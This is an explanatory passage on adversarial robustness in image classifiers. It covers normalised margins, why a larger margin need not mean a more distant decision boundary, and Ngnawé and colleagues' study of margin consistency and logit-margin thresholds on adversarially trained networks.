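Lyu and Li prove that training tends to increase the normalised margin. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training input correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. The weights grow without limit, but extremely slowly, roughly as the Dth root of the logarithm of training time. For ReLU networks, the proof covers gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and the version for ordinary steps needs smoother activation functions. The theory also excludes bias terms,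 although the normalised margin rose in an experiment that included them.

The normalised margin can increase slowly. On MNIST, a convolutional network had a normalised margin of about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs at a fixed step size. When Lyu and Li increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012.

For fully connected ReLU networks with a single output, the normalised margin is a lower bound on the L2 distance from each training input to the boundary. If the weights are scaled so that ‖θ‖ = 1, no layer can stretch its input, so the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Lyu and Li suggested that longer training might therefore make networks more robust, and measured noticeable improvements in L2 robustness on training and test images.

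### A larger normalised margin with a shorter distance

The lower bound can rise during training even if training does not select the network with the largest distances. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows why by comparing two small networks. The training data consist of 784 inputs with 784 numbers each. The first input has 28 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, the second has 28 in the second position and zeros elsewhere, and so on. The first 392 inputs belong to class A and the rest to class B.

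Both networks have one ReLU per position. Network 1 computes max(0, xⱼ/14 − 1) for each position j, and network 2 computes max(0, xⱼ/28). Each network adds the results for the class A positions and subtracts those for class B. A positive output means class A. Both networks output 1 or −1 on every training input, so they have identical margins on the training set.

| Network | Squared size of the weights | Normalised margin | L2 change that flips a training input |
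|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with a bias of −1 | 1,572 | 0.00064 | at least 14 |
| 2, with no bias | 785 | 0.0013 | at most 2.83 |

Network 2 has twice the normalised margin but is far easier to fool. An attacker can start from a class A input and raise each of the 392 class B positions by 1/7. The ReLU for each position then contributes 1/196, and together they lower the output from 1 to −1. This change has an L2 length of only 2.83, and half of it reaches the boundary. In network 1, the bias keeps each of these ReLUs off until its position reaches 14, so small changes across many positions cannot add up.

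The bias that protects network 1 also makes its weights larger, which lowers its normalised margin. The lower bound on distance holds for both networks, but for network 2 it is only 0.0013, so it doesn't show which network is safer.

Vardi and colleagues prove that training leads to this kind of fragility in two-layer ReLU networks of any width, provided that the training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another and few enough relative to their dimension. A single small change, added or subtracted according to the label, flips the network's prediction on every training input, even though a network that resists much larger changes exists. In their experiments with random inputs and random labels, this also held for many more training inputs than the theorem allows. At least 92% of the inputs had almost exactly the smallest margin, and one small perturbation flipped the predictions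 on all of these. The theorem covers only training inputs and shallow networks, so it does not establish what happens in deep image classifiers, but it does show that a large normalised margin is not a reliable sign of a distant boundary.

### Margin consistency

A user who only wants to know which inputs are most fragile needs the logit margin to rank inputs correctly, but doesn't need it to guarantee a distance. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the first has a logit margin less than or equal to the second's exactly when the same is true of their input-space margins.

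They prove that a threshold on the logit margin can separate robust from non-robust inputs at every perturbation size ε if and only if this property holds. An input is non-robust at ε if its distance to the boundary is at most ε. Suppose the property holds. Take any finite set of inputs, and let the threshold λ be the logit margin of the non-robust input furthest from the boundary. Every other non-robust input is at the same distance or closer, so its logit margin is at most λ. Every robust input is further away, so its logit margin is larger than λ.

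Conversely, a margin threshold can fail when margins and distances rank two inputs in opposite orders. In the earlier example with slopes of 50 and 2, the margins are 5 and 2, but the distances are 0.1 and 1. At ε = 0.5, only the first input is non-robust. Any threshold high enough to flag it also flags the second, so no threshold separates them.

A Lipschitz constant alone does not prevent such reversals. If every input's logit margin also had to be at least ℓ times its distance to the decision boundary, with ℓ positive, then logit margins would correctly rank any two inputs whose distances differ by more than a factor of L/ℓ. In the example, that factor is 25 and the distances differ only tenfold, so a reversal is possible. The ranking becomes more reliable as L and ℓ approach each other, and for the signed distance function they are equal.

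### Distance in feature space

Ngnawé and colleagues explain why robust networks might come close to this. A classifier's last layer is linear, and the layers before it turn the picture into a list of numbers called features. In this feature space the decision boundaries are flat, so the distance to the boundary between the top class i and another class j has an exact formula:

(zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖,

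where wᵢ and wⱼ are the two classes' weight vectors in the last layer, and the norm matches the one used for distance. If every pair of weight vectors is equally far apart, the logit margin is proportional to the distance in feature space. This assumption turned out to be close enough in practice. Replacing the logit margin with the exact feature-space margin changed the rank correlation with estimated input distance by at most 0.04 on the networks they compared.

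To get from features to pixels, Ngnawé and colleagues hypothesise that robust networks preserve distances, up to a constant factor, when an input moves straight towards the boundary. The feature-space distance between an image and its nearest known adversarial example would then be proportional to the pixel distance. They found that this feature distance correlates with both the pixel distance and the logit margin, which supports the hypothesis but does not prove it.

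The feature-space margin still has no absolute meaning, because the scale of the features is arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the features by 100 and dividing the last layer's weights by 100 leaves every logit unchanged but makes every feature-space margin 100 times larger.

### The test on adversarially trained networks

Ngnawé and colleagues measured 32 networks trained to resist L-infinity changes, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, most of them from a public collection. They chose robust networks because nearly every input to an ordinary network is non-robust at the usual ε, which leaves few robust inputs to distinguish from the rest. For all 10,000 test images, they estimated the distance to the boundary with the FAB attack, placing no limit on the size of the change.

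They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. A τ of 0.85 means that about 92% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings. For 30 of the 32 networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85 (the maximum is 0.86 in their text but 0.85 in their table). The table here lists the two exceptions and three of the other networks. Its third column gives the probability that a randomly chosen non-robust image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one, at ε = 8/255.

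| Network | Kendall's τ | Non-robust image has the smaller margin | Robust images flagged when catching 95% of non-robust ones | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues' method, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 67% | 83% | 41% |
| Xu and colleagues' method, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 83% | 83% | 64% |
| Weakest of the other 17, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 93% | 30% | 39% |
| Strongest, CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 98% | 13% | 51% |
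| Among the strongest, CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 98% | 12% | 29% |

A single forward pass therefore detects most fragile images in most of these networks. It also reduces the computation needed for evaluation. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked only 500 images to choose a logit threshold, then estimated robust accuracy on all 10,000 from the logit margins and labels. The estimates were close for the strongly consistent networks and inaccurate for the two exceptions.

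The results also held for five ImageNet networks, with τ from 0.63 to 0.78 on 1,000 images, and for ten CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist L2 changes, with τ from 0.66 to 0.80.

### The two exceptions

Ding and colleagues (2020) and Xu and colleagues (2023) designed their training methods to enlarge input-space margins, yet their networks had the least informative logit margins. Xu and colleagues' network was the third most robust of the 19 on CIFAR-10. Ngnawé and colleagues found no relation between a network's robust accuracy and its margin consistency, so a more robust network does not necessarily have a more informative logit margin.

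Two networks are too few to show that the training objective is the cause. An L2-trained network that appears to come from Ding and colleagues' method scored 0.66, the lowest of its group but close to the others. Moving the boundary by different amounts for different images may leave the logits steeper near some images than near others, which could explain the result. Testing this would require measuring the steepness around individual images.

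The exceptions' features contained more information about distance than their logit margins did. Ngnawé and colleagues used 5,000 training images to train a small second network that predicts an image's estimated distance to the decision boundary from its features. Kendall's τ rose from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62. The share of robust images wrongly flagged fell from 83% to 51% for one network and to 33% for the other. This method requires 5,000 distance estimates and a second model, whereas an ordinary prediction already provides the logit margin.

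Very long training could also weaken the ranking. Ngnawé and colleagues point to neural collapse, in which the features of each class converge towards a single point if training continues after the network labels every training image correctly. Images with nearly identical features have nearly identical logit margins, even if their distances from the boundary differ. The continued training that raises Lyu and Li's normalised margin could therefore make the logit margin less useful for ranking inputs.

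### One threshold for each network

Margin consistency doesn't make logit margins comparable between networks, because rescaling a network's logits changes its threshold but not its ranking of inputs. Trained networks already differ in scale. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the logit threshold that catches 95% of non-robust images ranged from 1.20 to 11.04 across networks, so a logit margin of 5 is above the threshold for one network and below it for another. The network with the 11.04 threshold had 37% robust accuracy, compared with 51% for the network with the 1.20 threshold.

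Each threshold is set using an attack, so it is only as reliable as that attack. Ngnawé and colleagues checked their distances by comparing the share of images that were correctly classified and more than 8/255 from the boundary with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed on average by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100. This is reassuring, but the check is not fully independent, because AutoAttack includes a version of FAB, and it covers only one radius. If a network masked its gradients, the estimated distances would be too large, and a threshold fitted to them would label fragile images as robust. Ngnawé and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an attack that succeeds on enough images.

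The flag also gives no information about whether the label is correct, since a misclassified image can be far from the boundary.

### Images that an attacker has already changed

All of these rankings concern unaltered test images. Suppose instead that an attacker changes x by at most ε to make an image x′, and the network gives x′ a different label. Then x′ is within ε of the boundary, because x is within ε of x′ and on the other side. If margin consistency held perfectly for every possible input, x′ would have a logit margin below the threshold for ε, and the network would flag every successful attack of that size.

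There is reason to doubt that this defence would hold. Ngnawé and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly. Even the most consistent networks rank some pairs of unaltered images in the wrong order, and an attacker needs only one altered image that the network misclassifies with a large logit margin.

Ngnawé and colleagues leave specially crafted inputs to future research, but they did examine the adversarial examples that FAB produced. In every strongly consistent network, 99% of these examples had logit margins below the detection threshold and would be flagged. The closest case was 1.32 against a threshold of 2.02. This is weak evidence about a determined attacker, because FAB looks for the nearest point across the boundary, where the top two logits are almost equal. An attacker who knew about the flag would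 keep moving past the boundary until the margin exceeded the threshold. Carlini and Wagner's high-confidence objective already does this by requiring the wrong class to lead by a chosen amount κ. Setting κ just above the detection threshold and limiting the change to ε would directly test whether the flag can be evaded.

If the network's Lipschitz constant L is known, no such test is needed, because the guaranteed radius applies to altered images as well. If the logit margin of x′ is greater than √2 L ε, then every image within L2 distance ε of x′ has the same label, including the original. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, any margin above 0.71 proves that the attacker has not changed the label.
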